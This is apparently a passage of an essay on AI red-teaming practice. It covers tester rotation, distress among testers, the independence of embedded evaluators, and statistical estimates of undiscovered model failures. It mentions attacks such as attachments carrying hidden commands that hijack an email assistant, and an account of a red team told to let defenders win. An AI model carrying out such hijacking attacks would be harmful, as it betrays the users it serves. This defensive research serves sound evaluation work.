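Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found a larger effect among restaurant hygiene inspectors in Florida. A new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had reported on a second visit. This figure accounts for differences in how strict inspectors are. Jin and Lee think the likely reason is that inspectors pay more attention on a first visit than on later ones.

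The factory study may understate the effect of familiarity. Short and colleagues counted a team as returning if at least one member had been to the factory before, and 63% of the audits used at least two auditors. New members may have noticed what their returning colleague overlooked. But factories and restaurants also differ in many ways, so this is only one possible reason the two studies' results differ.

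### Why more reports may not mean better detection

Neither study could count the violations that really existed. The number an inspector reports depends on several things:

$$R = V d c + f$$

Here $V$ is the number of actual violations, $d$ is the share of them the inspector notices, $c$ is the share of noticed violations the inspector writes down, and $f$ is the number of false reports.

Suppose a factory has ten violations. A newcomer notices 60% of them, reports them all and adds an average of half a false report, for a total of 6.5 reports. A returning auditor notices 70%, leaves out 15% of those as too minor to mention and adds an average of a quarter of a false report, for a total of 6.2. These invented figures reproduce the gap in the factory study, even though the returning auditor notices more.

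Short and colleagues cite earlier research which found that new government inspectors tend to report everything because they aren't confident enough to judge which violations are risky. A returning auditor might leave out a minor violation because they can make that judgment, but they might also leave out a serious one to please a manager. The number of violations reported would be the same in both cases.

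An independent measure of harm can help show whether extra reports concern real hazards. In another Florida study, Jin and Lee examined handheld devices that reminded restaurant inspectors of 1,000 possible violations. Inspectors detected 11% more violations with the devices, and device use was also associated with fewer outbreaks of foodborne disease. This correlation suggests that at least some of the extra reports concerned real hazards. Although the study isn't evidence for rotation, it suggests that reminding testers of what nobody has tried yet might be a cheaper way to renew their attention than replacing them.

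A red team's reports are easier to check than a restaurant inspector's, because someone can repeat the attack. If the company keeps complete transcripts, independent reviewers can also find failures that a tester saw but didn't report. They could then tell whether a newcomer found more failures or only reported more of them.

### When a newcomer finds more

A factory auditor works through a set list, whereas a red teamer usually has to decide what to try. Habits may therefore limit a red teamer more, which would make new testers more valuable. But a newcomer to red teaming also has more to learn. The participants in Kim and colleagues' study of a Korean stereotype struggled at first, then quickly developed sophisticated attacks after their first success. A company that moved them to another task just before that success would have paid for their early attempts without getting the sophisticated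 attacks that followed.

Suppose a tester who stays on the email assistant finds four new failures in round two. A newcomer would find eight in a full round but loses a quarter of it to learning, and so finds six. Replacing the tester gains two failures. More generally, if the person who stays finds $s$ new failures, a newcomer would find $n$ in a full round, and learning takes up a share $L$ of the round, the switch pays off when

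$$n(1-L) > s.$$

With these numbers, the newcomer breaks even when learning takes half the round ($L = 1 - 4/8$).

The length of the round therefore matters. If a newcomer needs two days to learn, that takes up a quarter of an eight-day round but half of a four-day one. Assuming both testers find failures at a steady rate, each would find two failures in the four-day round. In a shorter round the experienced tester would find more, so the company should keep that person. SecureBio had four working days with OpenAI's Astra, which left little time for a newcomer to learn.

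If two of the newcomer's six failures repeat what the first tester reported, the switch gains nothing, because only four are new to the company. The four failures that the experienced tester would have found may also matter more. Someone who has spent a week learning how the assistant handles attachments may find an attack that relies on three features working together, which a newcomer would probably miss. If the company considers each of the experienced tester's four failures one and a half times as important as each of the newcomer's six, the two options are equal.

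Specialists who swap tasks may do much worse than this example suggests. The security engineer from earlier misses 20% of hijackings, and the language specialist misses 80%. If the language specialist takes over after the engineer's first round, 16% of the hijackings will remain unfound. If a second, equally skilled engineer takes over instead, only 4% will. The original engineer would also beat the language specialist by staying, as long as they found more than a fifth of the hijackings they had missed. A company with two engineers should probably have them swap systems before it asks either to test for insults in Korean.

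A team could also keep one tester and replace another, so that someone still knows the system. Testers could share what they know in a spreadsheet, which Microsoft suggests so that they can get ideas from each other's examples and avoid duplicates. Reading it will help a newcomer learn faster but may also make them fixate on those examples, so they should probably explore the system alone first.

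### When attackers also defend

Security exercises traditionally have a red team that attacks and a separate blue team that defends. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to generative AI red teaming, and found that several organisations had merged the two roles. One safety researcher described a working day that included studying new threats, planning and running attacks, and suggesting improvements to other departments. Another participant's colleagues divided up areas to attack, then worked out where and how to fix the problems.

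These people held both roles at once rather than rotating between them, but their experience suggests what could happen if a company moved defenders into attacking roles. One participant, a university researcher, said that red teamers who know how developers trained a model look for the bugs that training suggests and so fall into the developers' "defense trap". Inside knowledge may help testers explore a known weakness in depth but make them less likely to look elsewhere.

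Another participant said that a manager had told testers to use their imagination and not rely on attacks documented online, because engineers would have fixed those. This might lead testers to something new, but it also means that nobody checks whether the fixes worked. A tester who found the original failure is well placed to check the fix, while a newcomer looks for different failures.

Switching sides could also make testers less independent. One participant in Ren and colleagues' study recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. People in that position may find it even harder to press their findings if they expect to join the defenders soon. A tester who has just come from the defence may hesitate to expose a former colleague's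 mistake, or their own. Unlike a persona, working in defence gives a tester new knowledge, so the company may still want people to switch. If so, it should make sure that nobody is the only person to test a safeguard they helped to build.

Rotating testers within a fixed set of tasks also has limits. A participant at a social media company worked in a group of four, each of whom monitored a different set of keywords. Their discussions never went beyond the assigned words. They could easily have swapped sets, and might have noticed things that a colleague had missed. But they would still have had no reason to look for harms that none of the sets covered.

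Ren and colleagues recruited some participants through other participants, and they didn't count the failures teams found. Their interviews show how merged roles can distort testing, but not how often this happens or how much it reduces coverage.

### Limiting exposure to distressing material

A company may also need to rotate testers to protect their mental health, even if it then finds fewer failures. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares red teamers with content moderators, police investigators and others whose work exposes them to trauma. The standard American manual of mental disorders lists repeated exposure to traumatic content at work among the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. Most large online platforms now limit how much of the worst material their moderators see, though they were slow to start.

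Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red teaming carries an additional risk because testers take part in creating the material. A red teamer may have to think and write like a racist to get a model to produce the kind of message a moderator would only read. The paper cites an experiment in which participants who gave electric shocks to a simulated woman in virtual reality showed signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker but still measurable when she communicated only by text.

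That experiment didn't involve red teamers, and not all red teamers find the work upsetting. Ganguli and colleagues warned Anthropic's crowd workers about sensitive content beforehand, and the workers felt positively about the task. Still, if acting as the abuser causes part of the harm, moving a tester from racist abuse to sexual abuse may bring little relief. A tester who read other people's transcripts would no longer have to play the abuser but would still see the abusive content, while one who checked whether the email assistant leaks passwords would avoid both.

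Rotation also spreads exposure among more people. If a company needs 200 hours of testing for sexual violence, one person could do it all, or four people could do 50 hours each. If the damage builds up slowly, sharing the work may protect everyone. But if some people react badly to even a short session, as some of Kim and colleagues' participants did, sharing the work puts more people at risk. A company should therefore rotate only people who have agreed to do such work.

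It should also check who ends up with the worst tasks. One woman told Ren and colleagues that men had done most of the testing for AI-generated pornography when she joined her team. Men who found it uncomfortable moved to other work or left, and women gradually took over. Managers considered the women more "stable" and less likely to quit. This is one person's account, in a study with only two female participants, but it shows how moving some people away from distressing work can pass it to others. A record of each person's hours would reveal this pattern.

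The break-even calculation shouldn't determine when someone stops this kind of work. A tester may be finding eight new failures a round and still need to move to other work. The company could set limits on exposure first, then rotate testers within those limits to improve coverage.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading AI developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will red-team models, watch them develop during training and talk directly to staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said his company would offer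 similar access, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Four days is too short to learn how a developer works. Evaluators who stay for months have time to do so, but they also have time to acquire its habits of thought and make friends there. The factory study suggests replacing some of the individuals from time to time. If new evaluators need three months to learn their way around Anthropic, that takes up a quarter of a one-year posting and half of a six-month one. Staggered postings would keep some experienced people on the team. The study can't show whether changing the firm would help, since all its auditors worked for the same one, but Short and colleagues mention a precedent, a California greenhouse gas regulation that requires companies to change verifiers every six years.

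Anthropic may be able to use new and experienced evaluators at the same time. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic's agreement with Accenture isn't exclusive and that Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once. A new group could then search independently while another continued its work. But Accenture will also evaluate other developers, and may bring the same blind spots to each.

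Some evaluators know AI company staff before an evaluation begins. NPR reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, works in a research centre that also hosts AI company staff. METR has disclosed that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff, and it now has a policy on conflicts of interest. A founder of a British assurance consultancy told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. Replacing one evaluator with another from the same small group may therefore do little to reduce familiarity.

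Rotation alone won't solve the separate problem of payment. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. In the factory audits, teams reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid. The situations aren't identical, but Anthropic, like those suppliers, is paying for an examination of itself. A new firm paid the same way would have the same reason to please Anthropic. A fixed term that Anthropic could not renew would remove part of that incentive.

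Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers called in a public letter for evaluators who have no other significant commercial business with the developers and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. Accenture's other work is hard to reconcile with the first condition. METR would use its own money, which avoids the most obvious conflict, but it has disclosed that it relies on developers for unreleased models and free computing power, and that this encourages a cordial relationship. Independently funded evaluators would therefore also need a right of access that a developer couldn't withdraw after a critical report.

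### A trial that would test rotation

Medical researchers often use crossover trials, in which each patient receives two treatments in random order. Red-team researchers could adapt this design by having some testers switch harms between two rounds and others stay where they are. For the email assistant, they would randomly assign small teams of testers to four groups:

| Group | Round one | Round two |
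| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay on hijackings | Hijackings | Hijackings |
| Switch to hijackings | Abusive replies | Hijackings |
| Stay on abusive replies | Abusive replies | Abusive replies |
| Switch to abusive replies | Hijackings | Abusive replies |

All teams would attack the same version of the assistant, with no fixes between rounds. The rounds would be equally long and include any time spent learning, and teams would not see each other's notes. Judges who didn't know which group had made an attack would assess the replies and merge duplicates under a rule fixed in advance. They should also all score the same set of stored replies, as the judges in *CART* did, so that the researchers can see how much the judges differ.

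For each team, the researchers would count the failures from round two that nobody had found in round one. Let $H$ be the average count for hijackings and $A$ the average for abusive replies. The overall effect of switching is then

$$\frac{(H_{\text{switch}} - H_{\text{stay}}) + (A_{\text{switch}} - A_{\text{stay}})}{2}.$$

Suppose teams that switch to hijackings find seven new failures on average, and teams that stay on hijackings find four. For abusive replies, the averages are five and six. Switching would then add one failure per team on average across the two tasks, with a gain of three for hijackings and a loss of one for abusive replies. The researchers should report the results for both tasks, so that a company could rotate people into one and not the other.

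The teams that keep their assignments are essential because the number of failures found could change between rounds even without switching. It might fall because the easy failures are gone or the testers are tired, or rise because the testers have got to know the assistant. The teams with fixed assignments would experience all of this too, so comparing them with the teams that switch isolates the effect of switching.

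A drug trial in which patients switch drugs usually includes a break for the first drug to wear off. A break won't make testers forget what they learned about hijackings, and researchers shouldn't want it to, because a trick that works for one harm may work for another. To separate the effect of such tricks from that of fresh attention, researchers could add some teams of new recruits in round two. Those teams' results would also show how much is lost by bringing in people who have never used the assistant.

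Each group would need several teams, or one exceptional tester could decide the result. The researchers should record how severe the failures are and how testers feel, since a small gain in findings might not justify a large rise in distress. Two rounds are too short for testers to become friends with developers, so researchers would need a longer study to cover evaluators who stay inside a company for years. The first trial could use testers with similar skills. A repeat with security engineers and language specialists would show whether switching still helps when people have to leave the work they do best.

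## Estimating what a red team has missed

A trial that compares groups of testers can show which group finds more failures, but not how many every group missed. Two statistical methods use the testers' findings to estimate what remains undiscovered. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between testers' findings to estimate how many distinct failures a system has. Good-Turing uses the number of failures found only once to estimate how likely the next successful attack is to reveal a new failure.

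### Overlap between two teams

To find out how many deer live in a forest, biologists catch some, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch have marks, the biologists probably marked about half of all the deer. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, explain how the same reasoning applies to people who look for defects in one document. If two teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ distinct failures and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

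$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose one team finds 30 distinct failures in the email assistant, another finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found half of the failures on the second team's list, so it probably found half of all failures, which puts the total at 60. Together the teams found 42, or 70% of that. If 20 failures had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 36, and the teams would have found 34, or 94% of it.

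Two teams can produce a higher coverage estimate just by looking in the same places. Suppose an assistant has 60 failures, of which 36 are security failures and 24 are abusive replies. Both teams look only for security failures, and one finds 30 while the other finds 24. If every security failure is equally easy to find, about 20 will appear on both lists ($30 \times 24 / 36$). The resulting estimate of 36 failures in total is right for security failures but omits every abusive reply. Together the teams have found 34 of the 60 failures, or 57%.

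The estimate can also mislead when testers look everywhere but have different strengths. The security engineer in the earlier example finds 80% of hijackings and 20% of abusive replies, and the language specialist does the reverse. If the assistant has 50 failures of each kind, the expected results are:

| Pair | Shared | Found in all | Estimated total | Estimated coverage | True coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
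| Two engineers | 34 | 66 | 74 | 90% | 66% |
| Engineer and language specialist | 16 | 84 | 156 | 54% | 84% |

A company that chose testers by estimated coverage would pick the two engineers, who miss twice as much. If $p$ and $q$ are the two testers' chances of finding each failure, the estimate comes out at roughly

$$\hat{N} \approx \frac{N}{1 + \mathrm{Cov}(p,q)/(E[p]\,E[q])}.$$

When testers tend to miss the same flaws, the covariance is positive, so the estimated total is too low and the estimated coverage is too high. Testers with opposite strengths have a negative covariance, so their estimated coverage is too low.

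Estimating each kind of failure separately solves the problem here. Each engineer finds 40 hijackings, of which they share 32, and ten abusive replies, of which they share two. The formula then gives the correct total of 50 for each kind. Briand and colleagues cite a simulation in which grouping defects by how easy they are to find improved the estimates. But a company may not know which failures belong together, and grouping can't help with a kind that neither team found.

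Chance also makes the estimate uncertain. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), a study of betting markets, works through a refined version of the formula with a margin of error. For teams that find 30 and 24 failures and share 12, it gives a total of 59, with a 95% interval from 42 to 75. The teams could therefore have found anywhere from 56% to almost 100% of the failures. If they share 20, the interval narrows to between 32 and 39, although the true total in the example above was 60. The interval accounts for chance but not for teams that think alike, so similar teams can get an estimate that looks precise but is wrong.

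### Results from software inspections

Software researchers have had decades to test capture-recapture. In an early application, nobody knew how many defects the documents contained, so the researchers asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. Briand and colleagues later checked the method on eight requirements documents with known defects, which professionals at a NASA centre had inspected. The estimates tended to be too low. With fewer than four inspectors, they could be substantially too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough.

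For four or more inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others and uses an estimator called the jackknife. In its simplest form, the jackknife takes the number of defects found and adds $(k-1)/k$ times the number found by only one of the $k$ inspectors. If four testers find 42 failures, including 20 each found by a single tester, the estimated total is $42 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 20 = 57$.

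Attempts to correct the underestimate have had mixed results. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) reports a failed attempt to adjust estimates by the size of the error in earlier inspections. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, had more success with a correction based partly on experience, but their inspectors were looking for spelling and grammar mistakes. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, found that most evaluations favoured the jackknife version and that the field needed more experience of using it in practice.

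A comparison of two red teams has only two "inspectors", the number with which the method did worst. If each team has five people, the company can treat them as ten inspectors, but only if they worked alone and didn't share notes.

### The chance that the next success is new

For Good-Turing, the company sorts its successful attacks into classes, so that each class is one distinct failure under its merging rule. It then divides the number of classes seen exactly once, $f_1$, by the number of successes, $n$:

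$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If 15 classes each appear only once in 500 successes, the chance that the next success shows a new class is about 3%. The reason is that if we shuffled the 500 successes, the last one would have a 15 in 500 chance of belonging to a class that the other 499 don't contain.

A team may have missed well over 3% of the classes of failure even if its next success has only a 3% chance of being new. Suppose the 500 successes fall into 60 classes, including ten seen exactly twice. Chao's estimator, which ecologists use as a lower bound on the number of species, adds $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ to the number seen, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of classes seen exactly once and exactly twice. This gives about 71 classes, so the team would have missed at least 11, or 16%. The missed classes are rare, so they would make up few of the next successes.

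The 3% estimate has a typical error of about 1.2 percentage points with these numbers, according to a formula in Skorski's *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021), so the true chance could easily be 2% or 5%. To hold no matter how common or rare the classes are, a guarantee must allow a much larger error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes one that allows 23 percentage points for 500 observations at 95% confidence.

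All of this applies only if testers keep working as before. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the remaining risk as the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources, and a similar or less efficient tool, finds something the assessor did not. If the 500 successes came from engineers who write in English, the 3% applies only to them. Suppose a Korean speaker joins them, and 40% of her successful attacks produce Korean insults that nobody had seen before. Her first success then has at least a 40% chance of being new. Giving testers a new brief or rotating them would also change how the team works, so the engineers' 3% is not a reason to avoid bringing in somebody else.

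Testers can also lower the estimate by repeating an attack. If 400 of the 500 successes used the same password-reset attack, the remaining 100 contain all 15 classes seen once, and the estimate from those 100 alone is 15%. The 3% estimate from all 500 is still a fair forecast for testers who keep repeating that attack, but we can learn little about the assistant from it.

The two methods depend on these assumptions:

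| Assumption | Capture-recapture | Good-Turing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | One team's findings don't influence the other's | Earlier successes don't influence later ones |
| Equal findability | Every failure is equally easy to find | Not needed, but the mix of attacks must stay the same |
| Fixed system | Both teams test the same version | The version stays the same throughout |
| Reliable merging | Missed matches reduce the overlap and raise the estimated total | Missed matches look like classes seen once and raise the estimate |

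*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that automatic merging can miss matches because a program that groups texts by wording leaves paraphrases separate.

False successes also distort the count. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-team tool that reported many jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that simple pattern-matching judges flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless replies. If 10% of attacks work, only a quarter of the successes such a judge records are real ($0.09/(0.09+0.27)$). The rest could look like a long list of rare failures, so someone needs to confirm the successes before counting classes of failure.

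### From fuzzing to users

Good-Turing has a better record in fuzzing, where a program tests software by feeding it many generated inputs. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treats each input as an animal and each behaviour it triggers, such as a path through the code, as a species. He tested the idea by running a popular fuzzer on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates' errors were fairly small and shrank as the inputs accumulated, even though the fuzzer used earlier results to choose later inputs.

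Red teamers also adapt in this way, so the result is encouraging. But a fuzzer makes far more attempts than a team of people, and a program can identify each path automatically. Böhme calls his evaluation preliminary. Seven years later, *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) was still proposing to test how reliable such estimators are.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same fraction, $f_1/n$, to a product's trial release, counting each user's encounter with a defect as one observation. They prove that $f_1/n$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate (the value that makes the observed data most probable) in a model where every class seen once comes from an endless supply of unique defects. They also argue that, on average, the fraction is at least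 as large as the true chance that a user encounters an undiscovered defect.

The estimate exceeds the true chance only on average, which is a weaker guarantee than the "upper bound" in the title. In one of Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas's simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of samples. The average overstatement is also tiny for larger samples. A result quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* limits it to $1/n$, which is 0.2 percentage points for 500 observations. A company therefore shouldn't treat an estimate of 3% as a ceiling, and Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas suggest adding a margin for sampling error.

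The paper also claims that the estimate covers defects hidden behind other defects, because users can't reach the hidden ones yet. This holds only until someone fixes the defect in front, and the paper does say that each estimate applies only to the software as it stands. Suppose a bug stops the email assistant from opening attachments. Hundreds of users report it, so it adds nothing to $f_1$. Once developers fix it, attachments with hidden commands may hijack the assistant, a risk that the old estimate did not include.

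Red-team results don't meet the paper's main condition either, because successful attacks by testers are not encounters by ordinary users. Even public bug archives don't meet it, because people report most defects only once, no matter how many users are affected. The paper's only tests used simulated data.

### The closest uses in AI

No published work seems to apply either method to an AI red team's findings, but the steps do work on language models' output. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, repeatedly asked models to name mathematical theorems, checked the answers against reference sites, merged different names for the same theorem, and estimated how many more each model could name. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 against 702) but had a lower estimated total (1,064 against 1,189). A ranking of AI systems by the number of distinct failures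 found could also reverse once missed failures are estimated. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) uses similar reasoning to estimate how often a deployed system will meet situations that its data barely cover.

The study closest to red teaming, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), concerns ordinary use of coding agents. It addresses the problem of a developer who keeps checking the estimate and stops testing once it looks good. An estimate can be low by chance, and frequent checks make it more likely that the developer will stop at one that is.

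Their solution works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that at least 10% of sessions would show a new kind of failure. In the simplest version, a session with nothing new multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1, and a session with a new kind of failure cuts it to a tenth. If the claim is true, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore check after every session and reject the claim as soon as the money reaches $20, which takes 32 sessions if none shows anything new. The full method combines many such bets, with different stakes and starting points.

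The researchers tested the method on 5,001 real sessions, in which an AI judge and a clustering program had identified 538 kinds of failure. They drew sessions at random from nearly all of this collection, so they knew the true chance of a new failure at every point. That chance started at about 15%, and the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that it had fallen below 10%. The bound held throughout in 97.3% of 1,000 trials, compared with a guaranteed rate of 95%.

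Three thousand sessions is a lot of testing for such a modest claim. The number is high partly because the merging rule is fine, and a coarser rule would leave fewer kinds of failure to discover. Human labelling adds to the work. One version of the method combined an AI judge with human checks, which cut the number of human labels to 896, but it needed 8,943 sessions.

The method can also correct for tests that differ from real use, provided the developer knows how they differ. Suppose 40% of customers' tasks involve attachments but only 10% of the tests do. Each new failure in a test with an attachment then counts four times ($0.4/0.1$). The developer can't calculate these weights if human testers choose their own attacks, because nobody knows how likely they were to choose each one. Weighting also can't make up for tasks that testers never tried.

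The bound also does not account for severity, since a new kind of failure might be a typing error or a deleted company database. Kaur audited eight test suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones, a gap too large to close by extrapolating from common failures.

### Why a discovery curve goes flat

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct failures found against attempts or hours. Its slope falls as new failures become scarcer. If the Good-Turing estimate is 3%, the curve should rise by about three failures over the next 100 successes, or over the next 1,000 attempts if one attempt in ten succeeds.

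A flat curve of new failures may mean that few remain, but it can also mean that the testers are tired or too similar. Suppose five security engineers find 34 failures in their first six days and none in the next two. A Korean speaker then joins and finds ten more in a day. The engineers' curve flattened because they had run out of ideas. Automated attackers can get stuck too. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, one model never reused stolen login details to get into another service. Running it again would add attempts without testing that line of attack.

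To tell these explanations apart, the company should plot a separate curve for each tester, with the attacks in the order they happened. Researchers often smooth a curve by averaging it over many random orders, but this hides any slowdown late in the day. If one person's curve rises again after a rest, that person was probably tired. If everyone's curve stays flat until someone with a different background arrives, the testers were probably too similar.

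A red team's coverage of possible failures can seem to level off while it is still rising. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites research in which coverage under repeated sampling from AI models grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, over four orders of magnitude, so each tenfold increase in samples added about the same amount of coverage. At that rate, if 100 attempts cover 40% of a list of failures and 1,000 cover 50%, reaching 60% would take 10,000. A company that stopped at 1,000 would see little progress in its last hundred attempts, but an attacker with a larger budget could still find more failures.

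### Planting failures on purpose

A more direct check is to plant known failures and count how many the testers find. Briand and colleagues trace this idea in software to Mills. If testers find $q$ of $p$ planted failures and also find $r$ real ones, the estimated total number of real failures is $r \times p/q$. For example, a team that finds 15 of 20 planted failures and 30 real ones has apparently found 75% of the real failures, so the estimated total is 40.

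This works only if planted failures are as hard to find as real ones, and Briand and colleagues cite an objection that planted failures are much easier to find. If the team found only half of the real failures, there would be 60 in total, and the company would have mistaken 50% coverage for 75%.

Planted failures may also exaggerate how well testers complement each other. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested AI models on 15 real and 41 artificial software flaws. The models that overlapped most repaired six or seven of the same real flaws, while most models had only one to four repaired artificial flaws in common. The study measured repair rather than discovery, and the artificial flaws were harder for the models, which alone would reduce the overlap. Still, if a company picks testers because they find different planted failures, those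 testers may miss the same real ones.

The exercise should include features that work properly, because testers who report everything will find every planted failure. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites an experiment in which AI reviewers almost always caught planted flaws in statistical scripts but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts.

Planting failures is more useful for exposing those that all the testers miss than for estimating totals. A company could plant five hidden-command failures, five privacy leaks and five insults in Korean. If nobody reports the insults, the company has found a gap that the overlap between testers could never show. Testing an older version with known failures would be more realistic, but somebody has already managed to find those failures. Neither method can reveal a kind of harm that nobody at the company has thought of.

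### What a report must record

A list of confirmed failures is not enough for any of these estimates. A red-team report also needs the following:

| Record | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| Who the testers were, and who worked together | Similar or cooperating testers inflate apparent coverage |
| Hours and attempts for each tester | Without them nobody can draw a discovery curve or compare effort |
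| Each tester's target, brief, role and changes of task | Good-Turing holds only while these stay the same |
| Failed attempts | They distinguish a harm that testers tried to produce from one they ignored |
| Every repeat of a failure, with the name of the finder and the time | Capture-recapture needs the overlaps, and Good-Turing needs the counts |
| The merging rule, the judge's error rates and the system's version | All three affect the number of distinct failures |

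Hours are harder to record when testers work from home. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on a defence against jailbreaks, estimated testers' hours from computer logs. Its researchers divided time into blocks and counted the blocks in which a tester sent queries. They chose the block length whose totals best matched the hours testers reported in a survey, and calculated the uncertainty in the total. A company that asks testers to log their hours from the start will get a better figure with less work.

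Repeat findings are the easiest records to lose. A bounty scheme that pays only for new failures discourages repeat reports, and deleting duplicates from a spreadsheet erases who else found each failure. Either can make a failure that ten people found look as if only one person found it. The small payment suggested earlier for confirming a failure would also preserve the record of overlap between testers, provided they can't see each other's findings before submitting their own.
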